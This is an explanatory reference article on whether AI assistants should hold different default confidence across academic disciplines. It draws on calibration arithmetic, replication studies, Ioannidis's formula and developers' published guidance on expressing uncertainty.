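# Should AI assistants hold different default confidence across academic disciplines?

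## What default confidence means and where it comes from

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, about two research findings. The first question, from physics, is how much faster a clock on a navigation satellite runs than a clock on the ground. The second, from social psychology, is whether resisting one temptation leaves people with less self-control for the next. The assistant can answer both from its training, without opening a paper, checking a sample size or going over a calculation. Should it start out equally confident in both answers?

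Many people would say no and trust the physics more. That reaction has some merit, but it mixes two issues. Physicists may be right about their subject more often than social psychologists are about theirs. The assistant may also be better or worse at physics than at social psychology, and the satellite clock question requires a calculation, which is easy to get wrong.

Default confidence is how sure an assistant is of a claim before it has looked at the evidence for that particular claim. Every assistant has some default confidence, whether or not anyone designed it, because any answer sounds more or less sure. Developers use the word "default" in a related sense. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as overridable starting points, the assistant's best guess at how to behave when nobody has stated a preference. Users override that kind of default with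 an instruction, whereas evidence should override default confidence. If a user asks the assistant to read the ten best studies of self-control, its default confidence should soon stop mattering much. It matters most for quick answers, when the assistant looks nothing up.

### Terms for measuring confidence

If we treat confidence as a probability, calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, about 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated assistant holds at 70% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level.

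An assistant can do perfectly on calibration or discrimination and badly on the other. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because nobody could use those numbers to pick out the 40 mistakes. Now suppose it states 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. A reader who knew the pattern could sort the answers perfectly, but one who took the numbers at face value would trust 40 wrong answers far too much. The Brier score penalises both failings. It is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it's false), so lower is better. The assistant that always states 60% scores 0.24, slightly better than the 0.26 scored by the one with perfect discrimination and poor calibration.

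An assistant that knows nothing about a particular claim can start from the share of similar claims that are true. That share is the base rate, and the group of similar claims is the reference class. Picking the reference class is the hard part, because a claim belongs to many groups and each may have a different base rate. The self-control finding, for example, belongs to social psychology, but also to laboratory experiments, studies of a certain size, and findings often repeated in popular books. Setting default confidence by discipline means using the discipline as the reference class.

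Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of that choice. Suppose that 95% of physics findings and 50% of social psychology findings are true, and that users ask about each equally often. An assistant that ignores the discipline and holds every finding at 72.5% is right on average, but underconfident about physics and overconfident about psychology. Its Brier score is about 0.20. Using each discipline's own base rate improves the score to about 0.15. But the assistant still holds every psychology finding at 50%, whether true or false, so it has no discrimination within psychology.

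Real base rates come from checking published findings. Replication means testing a published claim again with evidence the original study did not use. For the self-control finding, a new laboratory would recruit new people and rerun the experiment. Reproducibility is a weaker property. A finding is reproducible if another analyst can run the same analysis on the original data and get the published result. A reproducible finding can still fail to replicate, because if the original result was a fluke, the same data will produce it again. The replication rate is the share of tested claims that replicate by a stated criterion, and it depends heavily on that criterion. For example, a new experiment that finds an effect in the same direction but half as large counts as a success under one reasonable criterion but not another.

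### Two sources of doubt

Field reliability is how often a discipline's published findings hold up when checked. Replication rates, which researchers have measured for several disciplines, are one way to estimate it. Assistant reliability is how often an assistant correctly reports or works out a discipline's answer. Researchers usually test this with questions whose answers they already know. An assistant's answer can be wrong because the finding is false or because the assistant misreported a true one.

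Suppose, again with invented numbers, that findings like the social psychology one hold 50% of the time and that the assistant reports them correctly 95% of the time. The chance that the finding holds and the assistant reports it correctly is 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.48. If results like the satellite clock's hold 95% of the time but the assistant works them out correctly only 70% of the time, the chance is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. The table adds two cases in which the assistant gets some help.

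| Answer | Finding holds | Assistant gets it right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social psychology, from memory | 50% | 95% | 0.48 |
| Social psychology, copied from the open paper | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Physics, worked out unaided | 95% | 70% | 0.67 |
| Physics, worked out with a calculator | 95% | 99% | 0.94 |

Field reliability alone would put physics far ahead of social psychology, 95% to 50%. Assistant reliability alone would put social psychology ahead, 95% to 70%. The combined figures favour physics, but by much less than its reputation would suggest. If the assistant's accuracy on the calculation dropped to 50%, the physics answer would also fall to 0.48, and below that the order would reverse. A calculator would greatly improve the physics answer, but perfect copying would barely improve the psychology answer, because the doubt there comes almost entirely from the field's reliability.

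This arithmetic ignores answers that are right by luck. An assistant can misreport a false finding and thereby say something true. If both questions had yes-or-no answers and every error by the assistant reversed the answer, luck would raise the psychology figure only from 0.48 to 0.50 and the physics figure only from 0.67 to 0.68. A bigger problem may be that multiplying the two rates assumes they are independent. A famous finding probably appears often in the text a model learns from, so an assistant may repeat it accurately whether or not it holds.

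The right default confidence depends on what the user asked. If the user asks what the experimenters reported, only the assistant's reliability is in doubt, and it can start at 95%. If the user asks whether the finding is true, the reliability of the finding is also in doubt, and the assistant should start near 48%. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, relies on a similar distinction in the document that sets out Claude's intended values and character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude can explain what a tarot card means without addressing whether tarot predicts anything, so long as the context makes the framework clear. The user can always ask about that next. Relying on this distinction is riskier with research findings, because people who ask what a study found very often want to know whether the finding is true.

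### Holding, expressing and writing down

People who argue about confidence across disciplines are often answering three different questions: whether an assistant should hold different confidence in different disciplines, whether it should express the difference to the user, and whether its maker should write down a ranking of disciplines. Someone can consistently say yes to the first and no to the other two.

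In Anthropic's instruction on holding confidence, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and careful reasoning, even where the result conflicts with the official position of a scientific body or a government. They also want it to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. So a discipline's official standing can't settle how sure Claude should be. The passage doesn't say whether a discipline's track record counts as evidence about a claim that Claude hasn't examined, and most of the dispute is about that question. The passage can be quoted in support both by someone who wants lower default confidence in social psychology and by someone who thinks Claude shouldn't lower its confidence because of a discipline's label.

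The same document says Claude should avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, and should acknowledge uncertainty when it's relevant. It calls deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treats it as a violation of the honesty norms. A hedge, meaning a word such as "may" or "suggests" that marks a claim as uncertain, is therefore acceptable only when the uncertainty is real.

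In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI says they should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The warning should be more explicit when the assistant is more uncertain or when a wrong answer could do more harm. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

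OpenAI attaches no scores to that order, but invented ones show how default confidence affects the way an assistant words its answers. Suppose a confident right answer scores 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. To get the best average score, an assistant should decline to answer when its confidence is below about 0.33, hedge between there and 0.6, and answer without hedging above 0.6. It should therefore hedge the psychology answer, at 0.48, but not the physics answer, at 0.67. If someone's safety depends on the satellite clock, so that a confident wrong answer scores −3, the upper threshold rises to about 0.71. The assistant should then hedge the physics answer too, even though its confidence in that answer hasn't changed. Hedges are therefore a poor guide to an assistant's confidence. A medical answer may carry more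 warnings than a historical one because a mistake could hurt somebody.

Differences in confidence can also disappear when the assistant words its answer. OpenAI tells the assistant to use phrases like "I think" or "It might be" instead of percentages unless a user or developer asks for figures. The assistant could easily say "I think" both for an answer it holds with 0.48 confidence and for one it holds with 0.67. Many users would therefore see no difference from a fine-grained ranking of disciplines, though a coarse one might determine which answers are hedged at all.

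The two companies tend to differ on how much to put in writing. OpenAI argues that a public text lets people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, gives critics something definite to object to, and forces the company to make any change explicit. By that reasoning, if an assistant is going to trust economics less than chemistry, it's better for economists to be able to read the rule and complain. Yet OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules will capture everything that matters in a model's behaviour, and it counts communicating uncertainty well among the broader skills that trust will increasingly depend on.

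Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules. They grant that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but note that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry about rules because teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader picture of what it is. For example, they say a rule to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up might teach a model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it's talking to. A rule to doubt social psychology could plausibly lead to a general habit of hedging or to contempt for the whole subject, though this extrapolates from their example and they don't report having seen it.

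Anthropic leaves room for something like a ranking. Its constitution allows for more specific guidelines beneath it, such as advice on weighting search results of differing reliability and information that helps Claude "calibrate its responses in specialized domains". Anthropic may publish some of these guidelines and use others mainly in training, without publishing them broadly. So a maker could write down a ranking that the public might never see, which would lose most of the benefits that OpenAI claims for writing things down.

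The guidance on honesty and uncertainty in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* doesn't assign a level of confidence to any academic discipline. The *Model Spec* does sort questions by type. On factual questions, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, whether the question is about inflation or enzymes. On moral questions, it should usually give context without taking a stance. Where there are several serious views, it should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. The *Model Spec* comes closest to naming a discipline when it lists historical counterfactuals among the questions that may have no definitive answer. These are still a type of question and don't represent history as a whole, since historians can be quite sure of other things, such as the date of a treaty.

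OpenAI has since replaced that edition. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and the revision also adjusts some defaults and drops much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found them "philosophically and practically similar" overall. This is only weak evidence that the guidance on uncertainty is also similar, because he was judging the document as a whole.

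Developers' published guidance on uncertainty leaves open whether an assistant's default confidence should vary by discipline, and people have taken three main positions. One is that disciplines differ in how often their findings hold up, so an assistant should start out more confident in some than in others. Another is that an assistant should judge each claim on its own evidence, because knowing the discipline adds little once it knows what the claim is and how it was tested. The third is that no single scale of confidence can rank a measurement in physics, a causal estimate in economics and a reading of a poem, because they are right or wrong in such different ways.

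## The case for different confidence in different disciplines

Supporters of varying default confidence by discipline argue that an assistant shouldn't be equally sure of a claim from chemistry and a claim from sociology, even if the field is all it knows about each. Similarly, an insurer that knows only drivers' ages doesn't charge them all the same price.

### The hierarchy of the sciences

The French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) put the sciences in an order that many people would still recognise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*, he named six fundamental sciences: mathematics, astronomy, physics, chemistry, biology and sociology. Their subject matter becomes less general and more complex along the list, and each science depends on the ones before it. Comte also meant the order to be historical, with astronomy maturing early and sociology,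 which he saw himself as founding, maturing last. He still gave sociology the job of coordinating all the others, so his order wasn't a ranking of trust, though it suggests one while the later sciences are immature.

Later scholars turned the order into testable claims. The National Research Council's *Progress in Science* (2007), a chapter in an American report on how to assess research, lists the traits that people ascribe to sciences at the top: more developed theories, greater use of mathematics, more agreement about methods and about which problems matter, more verifiable predictions, and faster progress.

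The sociologist Stephen Cole spent seven years comparing the natural and social sciences on such traits. *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (Cole, 1983) brought together the results, which only partly supported the hierarchy. Biancani's *A Hard Science is Good to Find* quotes his conclusion that there are "no systematic differences" between the top and bottom of the hierarchy in how much researchers agree or how quickly they take up new ideas. Some of his evidence came from reviewers' scores for grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation. The National Research Council reports that these scores were twice as spread out in meteorology as in economics, although they should cluster more tightly in the natural sciences if researchers there agreed more about what good work looks like.

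Textbooks gave the opposite result. In physics and chemistry textbooks from the 1970s, more than half the references dated from before 1900, whereas in sociology textbooks more than half dated from after 1960. The physics and chemistry books generally cited about 100 works each, and the sociology books about 800. Cole also compared these books with textbooks from the 1950s. The physics and chemistry material was much the same in both decades, but the newer sociology books cited only a small proportion of the sources in the older ones.

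Cole explained the contrast by separating a field's core from its research frontier. The core is what everyone in the field has to learn, roughly the contents of its textbooks. The frontier is where researchers publish new results, most of which their colleagues will later contradict or forget. Physics has a much larger and more stable core than sociology, but researchers in both fields may disagree just as much about new work.

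If Cole is right, an assistant's confidence should depend heavily on the discipline when a user asks about textbook material, and less when the user asks about last month's papers. In the two questions at the start of this reference, the satellite clock belongs to the core of physics, while the self-control finding was a frontier result that became famous. Someone who trusts the first answer more may be reacting to the difference between core and frontier as much as to the difference between physics and psychology.

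However, Cole measured agreement among grant reviewers, who score proposals before anyone has results and can all like a bad idea. So the spread of their scores doesn't show that new findings in economics hold up as often as new findings in meteorology.

In *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010), Daniele Fanelli, then at the University of Edinburgh, searched more than 10,000 journals for papers that used some form of the phrase "test the hypothesis". He sampled at random from disciplines with more than 150 such papers, which gave him 2,434 papers in 20 disciplines. He then recorded whether each paper reported full or partial support for its hypothesis (a positive result) or no support (a negative one). He reasoned that researchers tend to find what they expect unless theory and data constrain them, so if these constraints are weaker in the softer sciences,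 positive results should be more common there.

In Fanelli's sample, positive results were more common in the social sciences than in the physical sciences. Across all disciplines, 84% of papers reported a positive result. The share was lowest in space science, at 70.2% (about 2.4 positive papers for every negative one), and highest in psychology and psychiatry, at 91.5% (about 10.8 for every negative one). Once Fanelli allowed for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were around 5 times as high in psychology and psychiatry, and in economics and business, as in space science. With a further correction for applied research, the odds were 2.3 times as high in the social sciences as in the physical sciences. They were 3.4 times as high in behavioural studies of people as in physical and chemical studies of non-biological material. Biology fell in between.

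A high rate of positive results in psychology could mean that psychologists mostly test true hypotheses, in which case they would deserve more trust. Fanelli considers this possibility and thinks softer sciences are unlikely to have stronger theories, but he allows that their researchers may make more informal observations before a formal test.

Good guessing can explain only so much of a high rate of positive results. A study's power is the chance that it detects a real effect. If studies in a field have 50% power, only about half the tests should come out positive even if every hypothesis is true. Without bias, a positive rate of 91.5% would need average power above 90%, and Fanelli notes that power is typically low in social and behavioural research. Some of the gap may come from his counting partial support as positive. The rest probably comes from researchers leaving negative results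 unpublished, trying several analyses, or adjusting the hypothesis after seeing the data, all of which make published findings less reliable.

The pattern is loose, though. Physics and chemistry had more positive results than the general social science category, the reverse of the pattern. Applied disciplines showed no trend. Fanelli's statistical models never reduced the error in predicting a paper's result by more than 5.1%, so discipline was a weak guide to any single paper's result. He also scored the papers himself while knowing their disciplines, although an untrained helper agreed with him on 18 out of 20.

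In a larger study, *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) looked instead for signs of consensus. They compared nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines on features such as length, number of authors, age of references and how often two papers cited the same works. On most measures, biology again fell between the physical and social sciences. Biancani's smaller comparison of abstracts from seven Stanford departments produced a similar order, except that medicine ranked as more cohesive than physics.

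Fanelli and Glänzel come very close to proposing a rule for default confidence. They argue that claims in softer fields should go through more debate and replication before anyone accepts them, and they complain that journalists and policymakers discuss uncertainty case by case at best. But they add that physics and biology probably contain some soft fields, and that the social sciences could include high-consensus ones.

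### Why some disciplines might be more reliable

The case is stronger if there are reasons for disciplines to differ, such as how easily researchers can run controlled experiments. A writer trained in economics made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The writer believes mainstream chemists and condensed matter physicists (who study solids and liquids) almost without question, because these scientists can test their hypotheses easily and precisely.

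Economists often have to work from observation. To find out whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, for example, they have to adjust for anything that affects both wages and employment, such as a local boom, without adjusting for things that wages and employment affect. They also relied on a technique called two-way fixed effects, which compares groups before and after a change, until they realised how badly it can mislead when a policy affects some groups more than others. Among fields that mainly use observational data, the writer thinks modern microeconomics handles these problems best and nutrition science worst.

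Precise predictions also make a theory easier to test. A theory that predicts how many microseconds a satellite clock gains each day would fail on almost any other reading. The hypothesis that resisting temptation "affects" later self-control would survive a result in either direction. Fanelli suggests that softer sciences may test more of these generic hypotheses. Physical scientists also tend to have less noisy data. A geologist who checks a rock for a certain compound may get a plain yes or no and not need a statistical test.

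Another reason is that people who use a result may lose money if it is wrong. Auction theory grew out of abstract microeconomics, with little help from laboratory experiments. The Effective Altruism Forum writer trusts it anyway, because governments and companies use it in auctions worth billions and would notice if it were wrong. The same writer is much less confident in political science, partly because hedge funds and governments don't seem to use it much. Practical use doesn't follow Comte's order, so a heavily used piece of economics could deserve more trust than a piece of physics that nobody has had to rely on.

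Incentives can also push researchers away from the truth. *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream*, a 2011 post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes two tests outsiders can use to judge a field. The "low-hanging fruit" test asks whether the field has interesting problems that reasonably capable people can solve. If it doesn't, researchers who need to maintain their careers may produce work that only looks like progress. The "ideological interest" test asks whether political movements or powerful groups care about the answers. The post argues that ideological interest is usually the worse problem, because a field that only lacks interesting, solvable problems tends to exaggerate its contributions but remain basically sound.

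| Field | Solvable problems? | Strong outside interests? | The contributor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some theoretical physics | Arguably not | No | Experts may struggle to tell sound work from nonsense |
| Some computer science | No | No | Research drifts away from reality |
| Behavioural genetics and intelligence research | Yes | Yes | Hard to know whom to believe |
| History of the last two centuries | Yes | Yes | A lot of ideology presented as scholarship |
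| Nutrition | No | Weak | Probably "pure nonsense" on average |
| Macroeconomics | No | Yes | The clearest failure |
| Climate science | Unclear | Yes | Contrarians deserve a hearing |

These verdicts don't match the usual hierarchy of disciplines. Parts of physics do badly, while the contributor finds history on uncontroversial topics "often amazingly well researched". Historical linguistics is an exception to the first test because linguists reject unsound methods for dating the deepest branches of the language family tree, even though they have no good ones.

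The climate verdict shows how the second test can go wrong. One reader, once somewhat sceptical himself, replied that he had checked several common arguments, including that the temperature record is inaccurate and that natural causes explain recent warming, and found that the academic researchers had the better case every time. The contributor answered that the main target had been far-fetched papers blaming climate change for all sorts of things. That's a reasonable complaint about some of the literature, but an assistant that lowered its confidence in the whole field would have been too unsure that human emissions are warming the planet, which is very well established. Strong outside interests are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't establish which side is wrong.

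Neither writer tested these heuristics. The LessWrong contributor relied on personal reading and some experience of academia, and the Effective Altruism Forum writer admits having no empirical evidence that the heuristics work. Both are very suspicious of nutrition science, but agreement between two informal observers is weak evidence, and formal tests of what predicts replication are a better guide.

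### From a discipline to a probability

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis supplied a way to turn these reasons into a number. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the chance that a statistically significant finding is true. It needs three inputs:

- R, the prior odds, is the number of true hypotheses that researchers in a field test for every false one.
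- Power is the chance that a study detects a true effect.
- Alpha is the chance that a study of a false hypothesis gives a significant result anyway. Many fields set it at 0.05.

The formula is:

Chance that a significant finding is true = (power × R) / (power × R + alpha)

The top line counts the true hypotheses that produce significant results, and the bottom line adds the false ones that do so by chance. If researchers test 1,000 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones, so R is 1, with power of 0.8, they get 800 correct findings and 50 false positives. The share of significant findings that are correct is 800/850, or 0.94. If a second group tests 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones, so R is 0.1, with power of only 0.3, they get 30 correct findings and the same 50 false positives, and the share falls to 30/80, or 0.38. Both groups used the same significance threshold, so a reader told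 only that a finding was "statistically significant" couldn't tell which group it came from.

Ioannidis also added a term for bias, the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. The last column below is for a bias of 20%.

| R | Power | Chance true, no bias | Chance true, 20% bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
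| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

In these examples, prior odds matter more than power. Cutting power from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the reliability of findings less than testing ten false hypotheses for every true one does, and bias does the most harm when true hypotheses are rare.

The prior odds can be far lower than 0.1. Ioannidis imagines a team that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia when about ten really have one. With 60% power, a variant that barely reaches significance has only about a 0.12% chance of having a real link, which is 12 times its chance before the study.

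Each reason for disciplines to differ corresponds to a term in the formula. Fields that try huge numbers of hypotheses have a low R. Noisy data and small samples reduce power. Flexible methods, ideology and money increase bias. Alpha also varies. Particle physicists usually require a result five standard deviations from chance before they claim a discovery, which is an alpha of roughly 3 in 10 million. At that threshold, a field with 80% power could test 1,000 false hypotheses for every true one and more than 99% of its positive findings would still be true, if it avoided bias.

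An assistant answering a quick question usually doesn't know the study's R, power or bias, but it does know the discipline. If these values differ between disciplines, the assistant can use the discipline as a proxy for them, much as a driver's age is a proxy for driving skill. Ioannidis describes R as "characteristic of the field", although by "field" he often means something narrower than a discipline, such as large trials in cardiology.

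Suppose the two worked examples describe two whole disciplines. As with physics and social psychology earlier, an assistant that gave every finding the average probability of the two, about 0.66, would be underconfident in one and overconfident in the other. Being right on average would help few users, because a student of the weaker discipline asks mostly about that discipline and would get overconfident answers nearly every time. The assistant would also be right on average only if questions were split evenly between the disciplines. If nine in ten were about the weaker one, only 43% of the findings would be true, and the assistant would be overconfident overall.

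Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree with Ioannidis about single findings but show that replication makes a finding much more likely to be true. Under the formula, assuming no bias, a second significant result from an independent study raises the chance that a finding is true from 0.38 to 0.78 in the weaker discipline and from 0.94 to above 0.99 in the stronger one. This narrows the gap between the disciplines from 57 points to about 21. An assistant can therefore have low default confidence in a discipline and still have high confidence in its well-replicated findings.

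### Guessing the inputs

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the inputs to these calculations. *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks* (Wren, 2005) argued that making the answer depend on the prior probability begs the question, because the prior probability is what researchers don't know. The journal's editorial, *Minimizing Mistakes and Embracing Uncertainty* (2005), accepted Ioannidis's argument that many findings are false but acknowledged that his calculations rest on assumptions about situations that nobody fully understands.

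Goodman and Greenland (2007) raised a more technical problem in a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect but thought the proof was partly circular, because the model lets even good studies provide only modest evidence. The model's bias term limits how strong the evidence can be. With alpha at 0.05 and no bias, a significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by at most 20. With 20% bias, false hypotheses produce significant results 24% of the time, so even a study with perfect power multiplies the odds by only about 4. Someone who assumes a lot of bias will therefore conclude that findings are unreliable, whatever the studies report.

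In his reply, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that the equations work with any significance threshold (alpha) and with no bias. He argued that even then, for most research that is neither randomised nor large, the chance that a finding is true probably stays below half.

A defender of different defaults needs to show only that findings are less reliable in some disciplines than in others, and can do so without settling that argument, which is mainly about whether most findings are false. An assistant that declines to estimate R, power and bias and starts out equally confident in every discipline is still guessing. It in effect assumes that the three combine to make findings equally reliable everywhere, a very specific assumption with little evidence behind it.

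This reply works well when disciplines differ widely in reliability, but badly when they are close. Suppose R in the weaker discipline could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and power anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The chance that a significant finding is true then lies between 0.38 and 0.83, still below the 0.94 for the stronger discipline. But if R in the stronger discipline might be as low as 0.3, its figure also drops to 0.83 and the ranking becomes uncertain. Rough guesses might therefore justify trusting chemistry more than nutrition science, but probably not ranking economics against psychology. Replication rates would be a better basis for close comparisons because they measure how findings turned out and don't require guessing R.

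Any such ranking would also need updating. *How to Make More Published Research True* (Ioannidis, 2014) suggests that some fields became more credible through practices that could help others, such as large collaborations, data sharing and registering studies in advance. If a discipline adopts these practices, an assistant whose default confidence is based on older criticism of that discipline will be too sceptical of its new work.

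The formula also raises a problem for using whole disciplines as reference classes. Ioannidis's illustrative estimates range from 0.1% to 85%, all for biomedical research. The highest is for large, well-run randomised trials and the lowest is for searches through thousands of possible associations. "Medicine" covers both, so the type of study, when an assistant knows it, is a much better proxy for R and power than the discipline.

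## The case for judging each claim on its own evidence

If the type of study is a better guide than the discipline, perhaps an assistant should ignore the discipline altogether. People who want one standard for every claim think the same evidence deserves the same confidence whichever discipline produced it, so a careful experiment on 3,000 people is no weaker because psychologists ran it. They accept that claims in physics may still deserve more confidence on average, but only because more of them have strong evidence.

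Once the insurer has ten years of a driver's record, the driver's age should matter much less. Disciplines may work the same way. Suppose psychology findings fail mainly because the samples are too small, and the assistant can see that a particular study had a very large one. If it still lowers its confidence because the study is psychology, it penalises the study for a fault it doesn't have.

People make this mistake with each other too. The historian John Hope Franklin, one of the few black members of the Cosmos Club in Washington, described how a white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black, but they all wore uniforms and Franklin didn't. She relied on a crude group average when much better evidence was right in front of her. This mistake does far less harm to an academic department than to a person, but the reasoning has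 the same flaw.

### The reference class problem

A claim's reference class could be its discipline, subfield, method or study design. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. The narrowest group, made up of claims that match this one in every known respect, is the natural choice, but it often contains only the claim itself, so nobody can work out a base rate for it.

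Psychology has enough replications to show how much the choice matters. In the 2010s a large team repeated 100 published psychology studies, and counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported an effect, 35 succeeded, but the rate varied a lot between groups. (The p-value in the last two rows is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no effect.)

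| Group | Successful replications |
|---|---|
| All psychology | 35 of 97 (36%) |
| Social psychology | 14 of 55 (25%) |
| Cognitive psychology | 21 of 42 (50%) |
| Simple effect of one factor | 23 of 49 (47%) |
| One factor changing the effect of another | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Original p-value below 0.001 | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| Original p-value above 0.04 | 2 of 11 (18%) |

Suppose a user asks about a social psychology experiment on the simple effect of one factor, with an original p-value below 0.001. The experiment belongs to four of these groups, with rates of 36%, 25%, 47% and 63%, and an assistant could defend using any of these rates. Few studies in the sample are likely to match the experiment on every trait, so a rate based only on those studies wouldn't be reliable.

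Differences between disciplines can be smaller than this. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims and found replication rates between 42.5% and 63.1% across six disciplines. Some of the psychology groups are tiny, so chance probably exaggerates the spread among them. Unsurprisingly, stronger original results replicated more often.

The reference class problem also arises when judging each claim on its own evidence, because study design and sample size define groups too. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) similarly argues that a doctor who treats a patient's risk as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which objective considerations should inform it. The most defensible version of the one-standard view is that an assistant should use the most specific groups for which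 it has enough data, and that a discipline is rarely one of them.

With a great many predictions, it is possible to partly resolve disagreements between two ways of setting confidence. Suppose one assistant sets its confidence by discipline and another by study design. A tester can take the claims on which the first assistant is clearly more confident and check how many are true. At least one assistant must be wrong on average about that group, so the tester corrects it and moves on to the next group on which they disagree. Computer scientists have proved that each correction improves the Brier score and that the two assistants end up agreeing about nearly everything. But bringing two fairly accurate systems within 5 points of each other on 95% of claims requires roughly 34,000 claims with known outcomes, more than 100 times as many as the 2026 project tested.

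### Solid and shaky claims in the same discipline

Physics has produced some of the most secure claims in science. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and engineers have to correct for it. But in 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived at a laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The result had a statistical significance of about six standard deviations, above the five that particle physicists usually require. That threshold protects against chance results but not against faulty equipment. The team later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable, and new measurements in 2012 were consistent with the speed of light.

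In economics, studies from many countries have found that higher cigarette taxes reduce smoking, and few economists doubt it. The claim that growth collapses once public debt passes 90% of GDP has held up much less well. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff popularised it in 2010, reporting that average growth above that level was slightly negative. In 2013, three other economists reanalysed the data and found a spreadsheet error, missing data and an unusual way of weighting countries. After they corrected these problems, average growth above the threshold was 2.2% a year. Higher debt still tended to go with slower growth, but growth no longer collapsed at 90%.

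In medicine, Cochrane's *What are the benefits and risks of different human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* (2025) reviewed 225 studies covering more than 132 million people. It found that vaccination by age 16 probably reduces cervical cancer by about 80%. Vitamin E supplements also looked promising in 1993, when two large American studies found roughly a third less heart disease among people who took them. Randomised trials then found no such benefit, and in 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against taking vitamin E to prevent heart disease.

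The Stroop effect is among the most secure findings in psychology. People take longer to name the colour of the letters when the word "red" appears in blue than when the word and colour match. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, tested this and nine other effects on students at 20 North American institutions and on an online group. The Stroop effect appeared in every sample, with an average size of about 0.9 standard deviations. Of the other nine effects, seven weren't statistically significant even with all the data pooled. The organisers had deliberately included effects they thought might be fragile, so these results aren't a fair estimate of psychology's overall reliability. But the same students took part in the same sessions, so neither the discipline nor the participants can explain why the Stroop effect was so robust and most of the others weren't.

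The evidence for ego depletion, the self-control finding from the start of this reference, is mixed. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) combined results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and found an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier experiments hadn't tired people enough, so they had participants do a demanding eye-movement task for 30 to 40 minutes before testing how well they could hold back a response. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations, with no detectable variation between samples.

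*Self-control and limited willpower*, a review sympathetic to the theory, treats its replicability as "now well established". The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, finds the 2025 result convincing but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue. The original theory held that a few minutes of restraint, such as resisting a cookie, uses up a special resource. Inzlicht argues that the new result doesn't validate most of the more than 1,000 earlier studies, the majority of which used short, weak tasks.

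He seems right about that. An assistant should be fairly confident that half an hour of hard mental work impairs self-control afterwards, and much less confident that resisting one temptation does. Setting separate defaults for cognitive and social psychology would distinguish the Stroop effect from ego depletion, but not the two versions of ego depletion from each other, since they share a subfield, a theory and a name.

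### When evidence overwhelms the default

Supporters of a single standard also argue that an assistant's starting confidence stops mattering once good evidence comes in. A Bayes factor measures the strength of that evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it's false. A factor of 20 is strong support, a factor of 1 makes no difference, and a factor below 1 counts against the claim.

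Suppose a claim has a starting probability of 0.5 under one default and 0.8 under another, and the evidence for it has a Bayes factor of 20. The Bayes factor multiplies the odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it's false. Odds of 1 to 1 become 20 to 1, so 0.5 rises to about 0.95. Odds of 4 to 1 become 80 to 1, so 0.8 rises to about 0.99. The evidence narrows the gap between the two defaults from 30 percentage points to less than 4.

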